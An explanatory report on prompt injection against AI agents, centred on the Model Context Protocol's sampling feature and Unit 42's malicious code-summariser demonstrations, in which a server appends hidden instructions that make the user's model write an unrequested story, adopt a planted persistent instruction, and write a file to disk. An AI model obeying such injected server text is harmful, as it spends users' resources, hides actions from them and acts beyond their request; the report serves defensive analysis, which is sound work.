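# Prompt injection through sampling and tool channels in AI agents

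## How outside text reaches an AI agent and what the user sees of it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. An attacker puts an instruction into text that the model should treat as data, and the model follows it. The harm depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that follows the wrong instruction writes a bad answer, but an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools and act over several steps, may forward private email or move money. Agents also take in far more text than their users type, including web pages, messages, source code and the output of other programs. Most users never look at most of this text.

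Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, dates the first report of the attack to May 2022, when the company Preamble privately told OpenAI about what it called "command injection". The researcher Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" that September. The early cases were direct prompt injections, in which the attacker typed to the model themselves, usually to get around its rules or extract its developer's instructions.

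Indirect prompt injection arrives in third-party content, and the user is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) is the early account of it. Greshake and colleagues examined what happens when someone other than the user prompts the model, whereas security researchers had assumed until then that the user did the prompting. They found that an attacker who can place text where an application will later retrieve it can steer that application without any access to it. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own.

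*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds a sentence to their CV telling the model to approve it. The sentence reaches the model even though the recruiter typed nothing unusual and the candidate never accessed the recruiter's system.

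### One sequence of text

A chat window shows separate messages from separate speakers, but the application joins them all into one prompt for the model before each reply. *Messages and Special Tokens*, a course unit from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, explains that the separate messages are an abstraction of the interface. The model retains nothing from the previous reply, so it reads the whole prompt again each time. All the text a model reads before it produces its next output is its context.

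Applications label each message by inserting short control markers into the same sequence as the rest of the text. The markers show where a message starts and which role it has: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for text returned by a tool. The markers differ from model to model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. Each uses its own markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. A model can interpret role labels only because it saw many examples of them in training.

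Training also teaches models to rank instructions by message role. OpenAI (2025) published the message format of its gpt-oss models, which has five roles. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to system messages, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages. Tool messages can contain text from a stranger's web page, so they belong at the bottom. However, the model follows this ranking only as far as it learned to in training, and no separate program checks that it does.

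Prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values to the database separately, so it cannot run a value as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as developers have prevented SQL injection.

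Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the way a passage sounds can override its role label inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity alone. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. The classifiers assigned the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was relabelled as user text. In that last case, they assigned the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

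Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the amount of role confusion the classifiers measured, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

Models form some internal representation of who is speaking, but a writer can imitate the cues it depends on. Models do have some resistance to injection. When Ye and colleagues put a plain imitation of a user's command into a web page, it succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model they tried except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. They interpret this as models mostly recognising familiar attacks from training and making little use of where the text came from. If so, a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

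### Host, client, server and tool

Outside text enters the context of many agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency regarded it as the de facto standard for such connections, according to the agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

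The host is the application the user works in. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example. A server is an outside program that offers tools or data to the host, and can run on the user's own machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. The host creates a client for each server, and this client is the part of the host that manages its connection to the server. A tool is a function on the server, such as reading a file or querying a database. The model itself chooses which tool to call and when.

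The design protects the conversation from the servers. Under the principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server receives only the information it needs, the full conversation history stays with the host, and no server can see into another. The design does less to protect the model from text that servers send. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to sanitise what their tools return and advises clients to validate it before passing it to the model. A hostile server will ignore the requirement to sanitise. Validation helps against malformed data, but a correctly formatted result can still contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

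### One request, step by step

Suppose nobody means any harm, and someone types "summarise this file" into a code editor connected to a server that can read files.

Outside text enters the model's context before the user types anything. The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. The host combines the lists from all its servers into one. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that, for Anthropic's models, these definitions go into a system prompt along with the developer's instructions. Anthropic advises describing every tool in at least three or four sentences, so an application with twenty tools that follows this advice starts with at least sixty to eighty sentences that the user did not write.

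The user's request comes next. The model reads everything so far and produces some reasoning, then a tool call containing the name of the file-reading tool and the file's location. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other software carries out. In this case the client sends the call to the server, the server reads the file and returns its text, and the host adds that text to the conversation. The host then runs the model again on the whole sequence, which in OpenAI's format includes the reasoning from the first run. In this second run, the model writes the summary.

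| Step | Text added to the context | Who wrote it | What a typical chat window shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Standing instructions; name, description and input format of every tool | The host's developer; the authors of the servers | Nothing, or a list of tool names |
| Request | "Summarise this file", plus any file location the host attaches | The user; the host | The typed sentence |
| Tool call | The model's reasoning; the tool's name and inputs | The model | A line naming the tool, sometimes with a request for approval |
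| Tool result | The full text of the file | Whoever wrote the file, by way of the server | A collapsed entry, or nothing |
| Answer | The summary | The model | The summary |

Strangers' words come in at two points, the setup and the tool result, and those are the rows where the window shows least.

The last column varies between applications because the Model Context Protocol does not prescribe an interface. Under its specification, applications "should" make clear which tools the model can use, indicate when it calls one, and ask the user to confirm operations. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, while a requirement would use "must".

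Some of the gap between the agent's context and what the user sees is deliberate. OpenAI tells developers not to show users the model's reasoning, because it has not trained that text to the safety standard of the final answer. Displaying the whole context would also defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, since a person who wants a summary of a file does not want the file printed in the chat first.

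### Where the user's view and the context part

What the agent receives and what the user sees can differ in four places. The first is input that the user's window does not show. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that the model reads a tool's full description while the host shows the user a simplified version. They also set up a mock marketplace of twelve servers, four of them malicious, and the 20 participants struggled to identify the malicious ones. Care at installation is not enough, because a server can change later. According to the NSA, a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without new approval, and users often are not told.

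An entire model call can also be hidden from the user. Even the harmless file request took two model runs but produced only one visible reply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature called sampling, which lets a server ask the client to run the user's model on a prompt the server wrote. In the protocol's message diagram, this extra run happens during a tool call, and the user's screen updates only after the server sends its final response. A host's developers can choose to show the extra run earlier.

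Applications also condense some output before displaying it. Most agent interfaces keep a history of tool calls that a user could open, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, consider this of little practical help because the logs are too long and complicated for a person to inspect. Investigators may also have little to examine afterwards, since the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational details.

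The fourth gap is that an agent can take a consequential action and mention it only in passing, or not at all. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user has no reason to look further.

Different gaps need different remedies. A prompt that showed the action before it happened might have helped the user with the missed deadline, but displaying every tool description in full would not have. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, to prevent exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

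### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Both the number of attempts and the number of successes depend on choices by the people running the test.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most scenarios, a second judge also scored the agent's final reply, and the attempt counted as failed if the reply revealed the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025.

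Overall, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. But participants could try an attack privately as often as they liked and submit only the promising versions for judging. The same successes amount to 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Even if a single attempt rarely succeeds, an attacker who can easily make many attempts has a much higher chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 0.5% success rate per attempt, that chance is about 39% over a hundred attempts. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and some scenarios are harder than others.

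Other features of the competition pushed the rate up. The attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers would have either advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks occur in practice.

For the same reasons, attack success rates from different experiments are rarely comparable. Song and colleagues reported an average of about 66% for malicious servers against five leading models of 2025, roughly twenty times the competition's overall rate. They ran attacks they had already prepared, with 30 attempts for each type. The competition's rate counts every attempt by 464 people, many of them beginners, including the drafts they discarded.

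## The sampling feature of the Model Context Protocol

Some tools need a language model. A server that searches for flights can collect prices with ordinary code, but a model is better at weighing a cheap overnight flight against a convenient morning one. To use a model directly, the server's developer needs an account with a model provider and an API key, the credential that gives software access to the account and lets the provider bill for it. Sampling removes that need by having the client run the server's prompt on a model it already has access to and return the answer, as Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025) specifies. O'Reilly's *MCP Sampling*, an article for developers, describes this as a reversal of the usual arrangement because the tool calls the AI.

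The client chooses which model runs the server's prompt, and whoever pays for the client's model also pays for that prompt. A server cannot require a particular model, because the client may not have access to it. Instead, the server rates the importance of low cost, speed and capability from 0 to 1, and can suggest model names. If a server suggests Claude Sonnet, a client without access to Anthropic's models might use a comparable Google model.

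Sampling has been in the protocol since its first revision, dated 5 November 2024. The maintainers extended it in the revision of 25 November 2025 and deprecated it in July 2026. It will keep working on 2025-era connections for at least twelve months, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* documentation.

### One request in order

The Model Context Protocol's developer guide, *Understanding MCP clients*, gives a harmless example. A user asks an assistant to book the best flight to Barcelona next month. The assistant's model calls the `findBestFlight` tool, and the tool's server collects 47 flights from the airlines. The server then needs a model to compare them.

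1. The server sends the client a message called `sampling/createMessage`. It contains the 47 flights, the user's preferences (a morning departure and at most one layover) and a request to recommend the best choice.
2. The client shows this request to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
3. The client sends the approved prompt to the model, which writes a recommendation.
4. The client shows the recommendation to the user, who can approve it, edit it or keep it from the server.
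5. The client returns the approved text to the server.

The server uses the recommendation to pick three flights and returns them as the result of the original tool call. If the user refuses the request, the client should send the server an error.

The model runs three times in all, once to call the tool, once to answer the server's prompt and once to write the final reply. Only the final reply has to appear in the chat. The server also controls what passes from the sampled answer into the tool result, which the model reads before it replies. The server's prompt can therefore affect the user's main conversation, even though the client ran it separately.

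The tool call stays open while the user reads and decides, which gives developers a practical reason to keep reviews short. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, a later proposal to tighten the rules, warns that network equipment with a short time limit may drop the connection before the user answers.

### The fields of the request

The schema from Model Context Protocol (2025), a formal list of every message and field, requires only `messages` and `maxTokens` in a sampling request. The server fills in all the fields, but the client has considerable freedom in how it uses them.

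| Field | Purpose | In the flight example | What the client may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `messages` | The prompt, as one or more messages with roles | One message in the user role, with the flights and preferences | Let the user edit it |
| `systemPrompt` | Standing instructions for this run | A sentence giving the model the part of a travel expert | Change it or leave it out |
| `maxTokens` | The longest answer the server wants | 1,500 tokens | Generate fewer |
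| `includeContext` | A request to add material from connected servers | Absent, which means none | Ignore it |
| `modelPreferences` | The kind of model the server would like | Claude Sonnet 4, with capability rated 0.9, cost 0.3 and speed 0.2 | Choose another model |

Sampling messages have only two roles, user and assistant. The flight prompt has the user role, although the server wrote it. The server also supplies the system prompt. Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are trained to rank instructions by role, with tool results at the bottom. For these models, sampling moves the server's text from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

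The feature is supposed to work that way, because the server sets the task. Training a model to distrust instructions in tool results therefore offers little protection here, since the model is supposed to follow the sampling prompt. Most of the protection has to come from what the client sends to the model, shows to the user and returns to the server.

The `maxTokens` field is meant to prevent runaway answers by limiting the length of each one. The server sets its value, and the field does not limit the length of the prompt or the number of requests. To control costs, a client needs its own ceiling and a limit on how often a server can send requests.

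The `includeContext` field has three possible values. The default, `none`, adds nothing to the server's prompt. With `thisServer`, the server requests context from its own connection to the client, and with `allServers` it requests context from every connected server. If the traveller had also connected a calendar, a client that honoured `allServers` might add calendar entries to the flight prompt. The flight server would never see the entries, but it would receive an answer generated from a prompt that contained them. This is in tension with the protocol's principle that no server can see into another.

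### What the specification requires and what it recommends

The overview from Model Context Protocol (2025) lists security principles for the whole protocol. One is that users "must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests". Others give users control over whether sampling happens at all, which prompt the client sends and which results the server can see.

However, the word "must" in that list is in lower case. In the Model Context Protocol specification, MUST and SHOULD have their binding definitions only when capitalised. The protocol also cannot enforce the principles itself, according to the specification. The capitalised rules for sampling, which are on the separate sampling page and in the schema, make approval a recommendation.

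| Rule for sampling in the November 2025 revision | Force |
|---|---|
| A client that supports sampling declares this when the connection starts | Required |
| A client that supports tools within sampling declares that too, and otherwise rejects requests that contain tools | Required |
| Every tool call has a matching result, in a message that contains only tool results | Required |
| Client and server handle sensitive data "appropriately" | Required |
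| A person is able to deny sampling requests | Recommended |
| The user can view and edit the prompt before the client sends it | Recommended |
| The user can review the answer before the server receives it | Recommended |
| The client limits the rate of requests | Recommended |
| Client and server check message content and limit the length of tool loops | Recommended |
| The design of the user interface | Left to the host |

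Most of the binding rules keep different programs compatible, and a developer could test them automatically. The exception is the rule that sensitive data must be handled "appropriately", which concerns the user's privacy. The sampling page never defines that word, so it would be hard to show that a client had broken the rule.

The first rule gives hosts a reliable way to avoid sampling. Sampling is optional, so a client that does not support it can omit the declaration and refuse any sampling request it still receives.

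Suppose two travel assistants connect to the same flight server. Host A shows the user the complete prompt, including the server's system prompt, and later the model's recommendation, and waits for the user each time. Host B runs the prompt as soon as it arrives and returns the answer immediately, displaying only a message that it is searching for flights. Both hosts can satisfy every requirement in the table. If the server had added an unrelated instruction below the 47 flights, the user of Host A could notice it, while the user of Host B would see only three recommended flights.

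Host B has ignored several recommendations, but its approach is close to what the developer guide allows. The guide says that sampling supports human control, "while not a requirement", and that users can choose automatic approval for trusted operations. Even among hosts that follow every recommendation, one could print the whole prompt while another could show a short preview with a button that opens the rest.

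The response that the host returns to the server has defined fields for the role, the content, the name of the model and the reason the model stopped. None of these fields records whether a person reviewed or changed the prompt, so a developer who wants users to check what the server sends has no standard way to confirm that they did.

### Changes up to November 2025

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024), the page from the first revision, already recommended the same forms of review. A person should be able to deny requests, and users should be able to view and edit prompts and see the answer before the server does. The revision of 18 June 2025 repeated these recommendations. They were still only recommendations that November, although sampling had become considerably more powerful by then.

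Sampling requests could contain text and images at first, and later audio, but the model had no standard way to call tools while answering them. *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025), dated 30 September 2025, proposed adding one. It explained that server developers had to either imitate tool calls, using elaborate prompts and extra code to interpret the answers, or limit themselves to simple requests. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lists tool calling among the nine major changes in the November revision.

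The specification illustrates the new feature with a question about the weather in Paris and London. The server sends the question along with the definition of a weather tool. After the user approves the request, the model replies with two tool calls, one for each city. The client shows these calls to the user and passes them to the server, which runs the tool and gets the two forecasts. The server then sends a new sampling request containing the original question, the model's tool calls and the forecasts. After the user approves this request, the model writes a comparison of the two cities, and the user approves the comparison before the client returns it to the server.

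A plain sampling request has two review points, one before the model runs and one after. The weather request has four because the model runs twice. In general, k rounds of tool calls need k + 1 model runs and therefore 2(k + 1) reviews. Five rounds would require twelve reviews, all within what the user may think of as a single tool call. A host that followed the diagram exactly would be tiresome to use, so developers have an obvious reason to combine reviews or skip some. The specification recommends that both sides limit the number of rounds but does not suggest a limit.

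The server runs the tools in this loop, not the client, so the new feature does not by itself let a sampled prompt open the user's files or call tools on other servers. Chafik considered a version in which the client would call other servers' tools during a sampled run, with the user selecting the permitted tools in the approval window. He left it out of the proposal but noted that a host could probably build it without changing the protocol. He also saw a high potential for privacy leaks in that version. For example, a user who approved a Gmail tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private email through the model's answers.

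Sampling has no tool role, so tool results are sent in messages with the user role. A message that contains tool results may contain nothing else, which lets a client convert it to the separate tool role that some providers use. The rule was made for compatibility, but it also helps clients distinguish outside text, such as a web page, from the user's instructions.

The November revision, which added tool use to sampling, also discouraged context sharing by "soft-deprecating" the `includeContext` values `thisServer` and `allServers`. These values remain in the specification, but servers should avoid them, and should not use them at all unless the client has declared support for context sharing. A future revision may remove them. Chafik argued that the earlier specification had never clearly defined what `includeContext` should add. This made sampling hard to implement in full and, he suggested,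 may have contributed to its low adoption among clients.

This restriction is weaker than the one on tools. A client must return an error if a server asks for tools that the client has not declared it supports. Chafik's proposal once contained a similar rule for context sharing, but the published version has it crossed out. Clients may ignore a request for undeclared context sharing, but they don't have to reject it.

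### The case for client control

The designers argue that sampling gives the user's side more control than letting a server call a model with its own API key. With sampling, every prompt from the server and every answer from the model passes through the client, which can inspect, change or stop either one. A server with its own key could send a user's data to a model provider without involving the user's software.

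The developer guide also argues that sampling is safe because the client handles each request as its own model call, apart from the main conversation. The server receives only the answer to the prompt it wrote, not the conversation. The guide concludes that server-initiated requests "cannot compromise security or access sensitive data without explicit user consent".

Some of this control needs no action from the user. A developer can write a client that always drops the server's system prompt, ignores requests for context, sets its own token limit and accepts only a few requests per minute. The guide's conclusion goes beyond these measures because it depends on consent, which in turn depends on review steps that the specification recommends but does not require.

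Reviewing the prompt helps only if the host shows all of it and the user reads it. Even the legitimate flight request contains 47 flights with prices, times, airlines and layovers, and few people would check such a list for a sentence that didn't belong. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, used a malicious code-summarising tool to exploit the server's control over the prompt.

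Reviewing the answer protects the user against a different problem, the leaking of private data. If the model received only the server's own prompt, its answer can reveal little about the user that the server did not already have. But if the client has added calendar entries, email or earlier parts of the conversation, reviewing the answer is the user's last chance to stop that information from reaching the server.

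The value of separation also depends on how the host runs the prompt. The guide describes separate model calls, but the sampling page does not require a sampled prompt to start with an empty context. A host that inserted the prompt into the current conversation would remove the boundary that the guide relies on, and the answer could draw on anything the user had said in that conversation.

Users also need to know why a request has appeared. A person who has just asked for flights can judge whether a prompt about flights makes sense. The designers meant sampling to happen only while a server was handling something the client had asked for, such as a tool call. But the November 2025 revision did not enforce this, and on one type of connection a server could send requests unrelated to anything in progress. The later proposal required every sampling request to be tied to a client's request, partly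 so that users would understand that sampling followed from their own action. The change was small in practice, since a search of the code-hosting site GitHub found only one project, the proposal author's own, that broke the new rule.

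## Unit 42's malicious code summariser

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 built an MCP server that summarised code but also added its own instructions to the prompts it sent through sampling. In demonstrations with a widely used coding assistant, the server caused the user's model to write text that nobody had asked for, follow a planted instruction in a later turn, and write a file to the user's disk. OffSeq's *New Prompt Injection Attack Vectors Through MCP Sampling*, a threat database entry dated 6 December 2025, links to the study, so it was public by then.

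### The threat model and the set-up

Unit 42 assumed that the host, client and model worked correctly and that no attacker had tampered with them. Only the server was untrusted. It might be malicious when the user installs it, or an attacker might take it over later. Under these assumptions, any harm comes from features that work as their developers intended.

The study excluded weaknesses in cryptography, attacks on the client's own infrastructure, and programming flaws such as buffer overflows. It also excluded the tricks that persuade people to install a malicious server, so it starts with the attacker already connected and gives no evidence of how often attackers manage to connect. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes attackers trying such a trick, with malicious servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges.

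Unit 42 adapted "Everything", a demonstration server from Anthropic. According to its documentation, reproduced in Glama's *Everything MCP Server*, the server is meant for developers to test their clients, not to be useful. Unit 42's version offered a tool called `code_summarizer`, which takes the user's code and sends the client a sampling request with a fixed prompt asking for a summary. In the list of tools, it would look the same as a legitimate summariser.

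The host was a code editor that supports sampling. Unit 42 did not name the editor or its vendor because other assistants that support sampling could have the same weakness. In the test, a user asked the assistant to summarise the open file, which was the Everything server's main source file. The assistant then called the malicious tool.

The server wrote a separate prompt for a separate model run and put its extra instruction at the end. It did not alter anything the user had typed, although Unit 42 sometimes describes it as modifying "the user's prompt".

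The protocol recommends that the client show such a prompt to the user before the model runs. Unit 42 explains this review step but does not say whether the assistant it tested included it. An attentive user could have caught all three attacks if the assistant showed the whole prompt. Otherwise, the demonstrations show what happens when a host skips the recommended review.

The study also does not report the number of attempts or the success rate, so it shows that the attacks can work in one assistant, but not how reliably.

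### A story at the user's expense

In the first demonstration, the server prompted the model to write a fictional story as well as the code summary. The model wrote both, but the user saw only the summary.

The model's full answer went to the server, which returned it as the tool result. The assistant then summarised that result again before displaying it, and the second summary left out the story. The server therefore did not need a way to hide the story from the user.

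Unit 42 found the story in the server's console output, which a user would have to expand and read. Most users would have no reason to do so after receiving the summary they wanted. The console output is also weak protection against a real attacker, who controls what the server logs. A record kept by the client would be more trustworthy.

Unit 42 cautions that this result reflects the design of the assistant it tested. Other hosts might show the model's full answer, warn about hidden content or have other safeguards. A host that displayed the full tool result would have exposed the story. But the story was hidden because the assistant summarised the tool result in its own words, which agents commonly do, and a good reply to someone who wants a code summary would leave out a short story. Unit 42 tested only one host, so the study cannot show how common the problem is.

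Reviewing the model's answer before it reached the server would have revealed the story, but only after the model had written it and the money was spent. To avoid the cost, the user or the client has to change or reject the prompt, or limit the length of the answer.

### What the extra words cost

Unit 42 calls this attack resource theft. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP threats and defences, lists it as "sampling abuse", in which a malicious server secretly uses the user's model to generate content instead of using its own resources. Legitimate sampling also charges the user's side for the server's prompts, but the user has agreed to the work or at least benefits from it.

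The story amounted to about 1,000 extra words. OpenAI estimates that 75 English words take about 100 tokens, which makes 1,000 words about 1,333 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for that model, the company's most capable one on general release. The story would therefore cost

1,333 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.053,

or a little over five cents. The table repeats the calculation for three cheaper models, using the price list from Anthropic.

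| Model | Price per million output tokens | One call | 1,000 calls | 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 5.3 cents | $53 | $5,333 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 2.7 cents | $27 | $2,667 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 1.3 cents | $13 | $1,333 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5 | 0.7 cents | $7 | $667 |

These figures are approximate because models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic notes that its models from Opus 4.7 onwards may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text than earlier ones. With the full increase, the story would take 1,800 tokens and cost 7.2 cents on Fable 5.2. The assistant also had to read the story in the tool result, which adds about one cent for 1,333 tokens at Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million.

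The loss is small for one person. A developer who used the tool 20 times a day for 250 working days a year would pay about $267 annually for unwanted stories at the Fable 5.2 rate, and a company with 1,000 such developers would pay about $267,000. On a subscription with a usage limit, the user would lose part of the allowance instead of money.

The server receives everything the model writes, so its operator could in principle use other people's models for its own work. Unit 42 lists such "external workloads" among the risks, although its demonstration produced only the story. Since deprecating sampling, Model Context Protocol has advised new servers to call model providers directly, so the server's operator normally pays.

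### An instruction that outlasted the tool call

The second demonstration began with the same request for a code summary. This time the server prompted the model to include in its answer an instruction about the assistant's later behaviour. The model did so, and the instruction became part of the conversation's context.

The user then asked for improvements to the code and told the assistant not to use any tools. The assistant replied with eight suggestions on things like naming, error handling and testing, all written in "pirate speak". If the assistant called no tool, the server had no part in that turn, so the change in style must have come from text left over from the earlier turn.

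The pirate speech was obvious to the user, but its cause, an instruction planted in the model's answer to the server, was much harder to see. A host can leave text out of its display and still keep it in the context, which the model reads again before every reply. The summarising step that hid the story in the first demonstration would not protect the model from such text.

Unit 42 does not explain how the instruction reached the main conversation. A sampled prompt is supposed to run separately, so the instruction probably arrived in the tool result, which the server returned after receiving the model's answer. Alternatively, the assistant may have run the server's prompt inside the main conversation. In that case, the planted instruction might have appeared there as the model's own earlier words, which a model trained to rank instructions by role would give more weight than a tool result.

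Unit 42 describes the effect as a lasting compromise of the entire session. The published example shows one follow-up turn, and Unit 42 does not report how many turns the effect lasted or whether it reached other conversations. Unless the host carries notes or memories across, a new conversation should normally clear the effect, since the model itself retains nothing between runs.

A playful style is a good test because anyone can see whether the injection worked, but it does not show whether the same model would have followed a harmful instruction. Unit 42 suggests that more sophisticated instructions could make the assistant dangerous, which is plausible, but the researchers did not demonstrate it. They also list data exfiltration among the possible consequences of sampling attacks, though none of the three demonstrations sends private data to an attacker.

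### A file the user did not request

In the third demonstration, the server's prompt included instructions to summarise the code and to use a tool called `writeFile`. The model produced the summary, and the tool saved the complete response to a local file.

Here the user did receive some notice. The response mentioned the file operation, but in the middle of the summary, where Unit 42 thought a user was unlikely to spot it. The tool call itself appeared in more technical output, and the user could have found the new file on the disk. Unit 42's text calls the file `tmp.txt`, but a screenshot shows the name `everything_summary.log` and a caption mentions a `.tmp` file. The researchers may have run the test several times, but they do not explain the difference.

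A more important gap is how the model reached `writeFile`. Unit 42 assumes the model has access to the tool. The malicious server provided it in the demonstration, and Unit 42 says another server, such as the commonly used filesystem server, could do so. But a model answering a sampling request cannot necessarily call every tool present in the host.

At least three explanations fit the description. One is that the server included the tool in its sampling request. The Model Context Protocol added this option only in its revision of 25 November 2025, eleven days before the OffSeq entry. The server runs such tools itself, so its own code would have written the file. If the server was running on the user's machine with permission to write files, it could have done this without calling a model.

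The sampled answer may instead have carried the instruction back into the main conversation, as in the second demonstration. The assistant's model would then have called `writeFile` through a normal tool call. One screenshot seems to support this, since it shows a command to invoke the tool written alongside the summary. If so, the client could have asked for approval as usual. Unit 42's general account of MCP includes a permission prompt before a tool runs, but its account of the attack does not mention one. The assistant may not have asked, the user may have approved the call, or an earlier setting may have allowed it automatically.

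The assistant could also have gone beyond the standard by letting sampled prompts use its other tools, which Chafik thought a host could probably do. This would be the most serious case, because a server that could only summarise code would gain access to other servers' tools.

Each explanation needs a different fix. Removing tools from sampling requests would address the first, strictly requiring approval for ordinary tool calls would address the second, and isolating sampled prompts from the host's other tools would address the third. The study's claim that the protocol allows "covert tool invocation" is hard to assess without knowing which explanation is correct.

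### Which effects needed sampling

Resource theft depends most on sampling. An ordinary tool result might also cause a model to write unnecessary text, but it would normally appear in the assistant's reply, where the user could see it. Sampling gives the server a separate model run and sends the output directly back to it, so the user pays for text that need not appear in the chat.

The server could have delivered the persistent instruction without sampling by putting it in the tool result, which the server also writes. *MCPGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerabilities in MCP servers, describes this ordinary form of indirect prompt injection. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) adds that injected text can change which tools an agent calls and in what order.

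A server can influence the model through its tool descriptions even before anyone uses the tools, as the security company Trail of Bits describes in *Jumping the line* (2025).

Sampling may still have made the planted instruction more effective, since a model is supposed to carry out a sampling prompt. But the model that later spoke like a pirate was responding to text in the main conversation. Unit 42 did not place the same instruction directly in a tool result for comparison, so its test does not show whether sampling helped.

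Writing a file did not inherently need sampling either. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on collecting intelligence about MCP threats, describes a weather tool that returns malicious content, which a separate file-writing tool then saves to disk. Security researchers call such a sequence a parasitic tool chain. Each tool works as intended, and the harm comes from one tool's output steering the use of another.

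An attacker whose server is installed on the user's computer may not need the model at all. The fake cryptocurrency servers that The Hacker News reported launched Windows malware before the agent made its first tool call, and that malware stole data and hijacked the clipboard. Anyone who runs such a server has already given the attacker a way to run code, so steering the model toward a file-writing tool adds little. The third demonstration matters more for a remote server, which cannot touch the user's files unless something on the user's side does so for it.

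Turning off sampling would therefore block the clearest route to resource theft, but attackers could still produce the second and third effects by other routes. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies 25 classes of mechanism that let an attacker's text reach the model through MCP.

### The recommended defences

Unit 42 recommends several layers of defence. Some check the server's prompts and the model's answers for attacks, while others limit what a server can do even if an attack goes undetected. Unit 42 did not apply its recommendations to the three demonstrations, so the second column of the table is this report's own analysis.

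| Recommendation | Likely effect on the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Scan the server's prompts for signs of injection and concealed text | Could catch any of the three, if the wording resembles a known attack |
| Scan the model's answers for unexpected tool calls, instructions about future requests, attempts to change the client's behaviour, malicious domains and exploits | Most relevant to the planted instruction and the file |
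| Flag unusual token use or unusually frequent requests | Could reveal the story, especially if the server repeated the attack |
| Use strict templates that separate the user's content from the server's additions | Could expose the additions, but the server normally writes the whole prompt |
| Remove suspicious patterns and control characters from prompts | Depends on the wording |
| Limit tokens according to the type of task | Would cap the cost of the story |
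| Remove phrases that look like instructions from the model's answers | Could remove the planted instruction before it reached the main conversation |
| Require the user's explicit approval before any tool runs | Could stop the file, if the user understood the request |
| Limit what each server can request through declared capabilities | Could stop the file, if the server had obtained the tool through sampling |
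| Prevent servers from accessing the conversation history | Protects private data; would affect the planted instruction only if the server's prompt had run inside the main conversation |
| Limit how often a server can request sampling | Would limit repeated resource theft, but not a single story |

Unit 42 says it evaluates these strategies but provides no measurements. It does not report how many attacks a filter would catch, how many legitimate requests it would block, or whether any of the three demonstrations still worked with a defence in place.

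The missing numbers matter most for the filters. Code and its documentation are full of legitimate instructions, such as how to install a program or which function to call first, so a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction could ruin an otherwise accurate summary. But a request for a story may contain nothing that looks suspicious. To catch it, a filter has to determine whether the request belongs in the task, which is harder than recognising a known phrase.

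Numerical limits are easier to assess without an experiment. Suppose a client allows 500 output tokens for a code summary, enough for about 375 words. The model could still start writing the story, but the whole answer would cost at most two cents at the Fable 5.2 rate, however much text the server requested. The limit works whether or not the client recognises the attack, but it would also cut off a legitimate summary of a large or complicated file.

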